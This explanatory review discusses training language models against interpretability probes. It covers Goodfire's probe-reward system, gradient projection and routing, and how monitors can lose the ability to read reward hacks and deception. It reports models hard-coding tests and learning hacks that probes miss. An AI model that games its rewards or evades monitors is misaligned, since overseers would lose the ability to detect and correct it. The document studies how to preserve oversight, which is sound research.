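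Some defenders of using internals in training also doubt that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be worth protecting as a test. The general probe in Wong, Engels and Nanda's study supports this view, since it caught only 51% of coding hacks before training. The argument is weaker for the future, because training that makes today's probes unreliable may also damage the internal representations that better tools could have read later.

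Defenders disagree about which versions are safe. Some worry most about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, because this pressures the model to become unreadable to any probe of that type. With a fixed probe, researchers can hope that a new one fitted afterwards will still work. Fel and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this worry, since their small network became hard for linear probes to read when they kept recomputing the blocked direction. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests that periodic refitting might help, though it reports that refitting made little difference to how often models ended up honest.

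*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) takes a middle position. It favours being more open to training on proxies for good behaviour, but accepts that this partly optimises for misbehaviour the proxies miss. Several people in the debate could accept a rule that some measures are kept out of training, and that these are not closely related to the ones used in it.

### Goodfire's probe rewards

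The interpretability company Goodfire has the most developed example of such training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own false claims. Their system works as follows:

1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it.
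3. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma assigns.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the data used to train the probes. The probes use attention over many tokens, so they are more flexible than a single direction. During reinforcement learning, the reward probes took the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as input. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

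They report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running when people use the model. The full system also generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose one.

| Source of the reduction | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
| Corrections placed in an answer improve the rest of it | 35% |
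| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13% |

The model's own behaviour changed only modestly. The untrained model already achieved a total reduction of about 30% with the same monitoring and with its corrections placed in the answer. Goodfire attributes 24.9 points of this reduction to the effect of corrections on later text.

The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10% doesn't come from saying less. Nine of ten benchmark scores stayed within about a point, and the tenth, the knowledge test MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The monitoring caught only 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers, and 42% of those it caught were not properly resolved. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the system gets credit for any mistake it learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked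 many labels by hand to limit this problem.

The reward probes still worked after 360 training steps, which is the important result for the dispute over monitoring. Corrections chosen by applying the probes to the trained model's activations succeeded about as often as those chosen using the frozen copy's activations. This comparison used one training run. Goodfire concludes that changing the behaviour was much easier than changing the representations.

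The frozen copy makes this a mild test of the objection, because the model in training couldn't earn reward by changing how it represented a claim. The setup resembles an ordinary reward model, which also turns a network's activations into a score for a text. Gemma could also always earn some reward honestly, by admitting that it wasn't sure. A coding model facing a problem it can't solve has no such option if it is rewarded only for passing the tests. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change their result. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution interview with two of its leaders, Goodfire acknowledges that its techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

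### Whether projection and routing are safer than a penalty

Gradient projection and gradient routing don't reward a model for representing a hack differently, but whether this exempts them from the objection is disputed. In the online exchange *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), one participant suggests that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply may be fundamentally different from penalising bad thoughts. Another replies that it would be different only if developers understood every part, because otherwise the training pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

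The claim that projection is safer for monitoring rests on three premises:

- Nothing in the loss or the reward depends on the component along the blocked direction.
- Without such a term, training leaves the hack as readable as it was.
- The block gives training no other reason to favour hacks that lack the direction.

The first is true of projection and of ablation hooks. It distinguishes them from a penalty in the loss, whose gradient directly changes how the model represents the same text. They differ less from a penalty in the reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, never pass a gradient through a probe in the reward.

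Taufeeque and colleagues also found that their general deception probes failed after training in which no term acted on the direction. This counts against the premise that a hack stays readable without such a term. If representations drift this much anyway, a method that avoids rewarding the drift may preserve less readability than its supporters hope.

The premise about other reasons is the weakest for projection. Suppose that, at the start, hacks that use a direction d are 100 times as common as hacks that don't, and that both earn the same reward. If ordinary training strengthens both in the same proportion, about 99% of the hacks at the end still use d, and a monitor that reads d can detect them. If a block stops only the hacks that use d, none of the remaining hacks use it. The reward is the same in both runs and contains no term for the monitor, so the task reward alone is enough to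 favour hacks that the block doesn't stop.

Goodfire advocates training on internals but makes the same prediction. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, writes that if fitting the data requires a concept, projecting its direction out of the gradient will eventually fail because the model will express the concept in another way. The essay reports no experiment testing this, but the return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM is consistent with it. McGrath's principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent by making an alternative easier to learn than the unwanted lesson, instead of only obstructing that lesson.

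Projection could still be safer if the model learns honest solutions before it develops a substitute for the removed direction. But a penalty in the reward has the same advantage, and it worked in Fel and colleagues' number task. Projection is therefore plausibly safer than a penalty in the loss, but there is little reason to expect it to be much safer than a penalty in the reward.

The case for routing is stronger because the hack is still rewarded and the disposable part can learn it in the usual way, so there is less pressure for the model to learn it by another route. In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, although this depended on details such as doubling the updates from flagged hacks.

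Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, argues more generally that letting a reading of a system's internals influence the reward avoids the most obvious failure if the reward doesn't directly change the part being read. Byrnes thinks the approach might still fail for other reasons. The argument draws on an account of the human brain in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. In that account, compassion can depend on a belief about a friend without giving the brain a direct incentive to distort that belief. Language models have no such separation, so Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about them. Byrnes later added that even a separated system would reinforce undetected deception if it arose by chance.

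One commenter proposed creating the separation with gradient routing, so that rewards based on internals would update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether training could create them without making the model less capable.

### Measurements that would decide it

A fair comparison would train the same model on the same task with projection, with routing, with each kind of penalty, and with no intervention. The run with no intervention is needed because representations drift in ordinary training.

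| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The original direction, applied to the same answers in the trained model and in a frozen original | Whether the model's representations changed, or only its text |
| A fresh probe, trained on labelled hacks from the finished model | Whether a probe can still find the information at all |
| Held-out directions, fitted on other data or layers and never used in training | Whether an independent check still works |

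A good result from a fresh probe would be only partly reassuring. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, a fresh probe for the coding task, trained on labelled examples of hard-coding, detected it perfectly, while the general deception probes failed. A developer looking for unanticipated hacks wouldn't have labelled examples of them and would have to depend on the general probes.

Held-out directions are closer to what that developer needs, but they must fail on different cases from the direction used in training. If two detectors each miss 10% of hacks independently, both miss the same hack only 1% of the time, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same hacks as the first. McGrath suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, in training, and keeping those that need more, such as language models that answer questions about another model's activations,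 for testing. He concedes that many current tools are based on the same assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be.

Researchers would also need hacks to test the detectors on, and a method that removes hacking completely leaves none. The failure of the first vGROUT experiment shows why hacks from another source are a poor replacement. It would be better to prompt the finished model to cheat, as Ward and colleagues did with their coding agents, but those hacks might be too obvious to test the detectors well. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* (2026) argues that the subtle hacks for which a probe would be most useful almost never appear in this kind of training, so reinforcement learning cannot strengthen them.

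The claim that projection is safer would gain support if, at the same hack rate, held-out directions lost less accuracy under projection than under a penalty, and no more than in ordinary training. It would be weakened if hacking returned under projection in a form that those directions failed to detect. Researchers would need to repeat these measurements throughout training, because a substitute may take more than one epoch to appear, as it did under BLOCK-EM.
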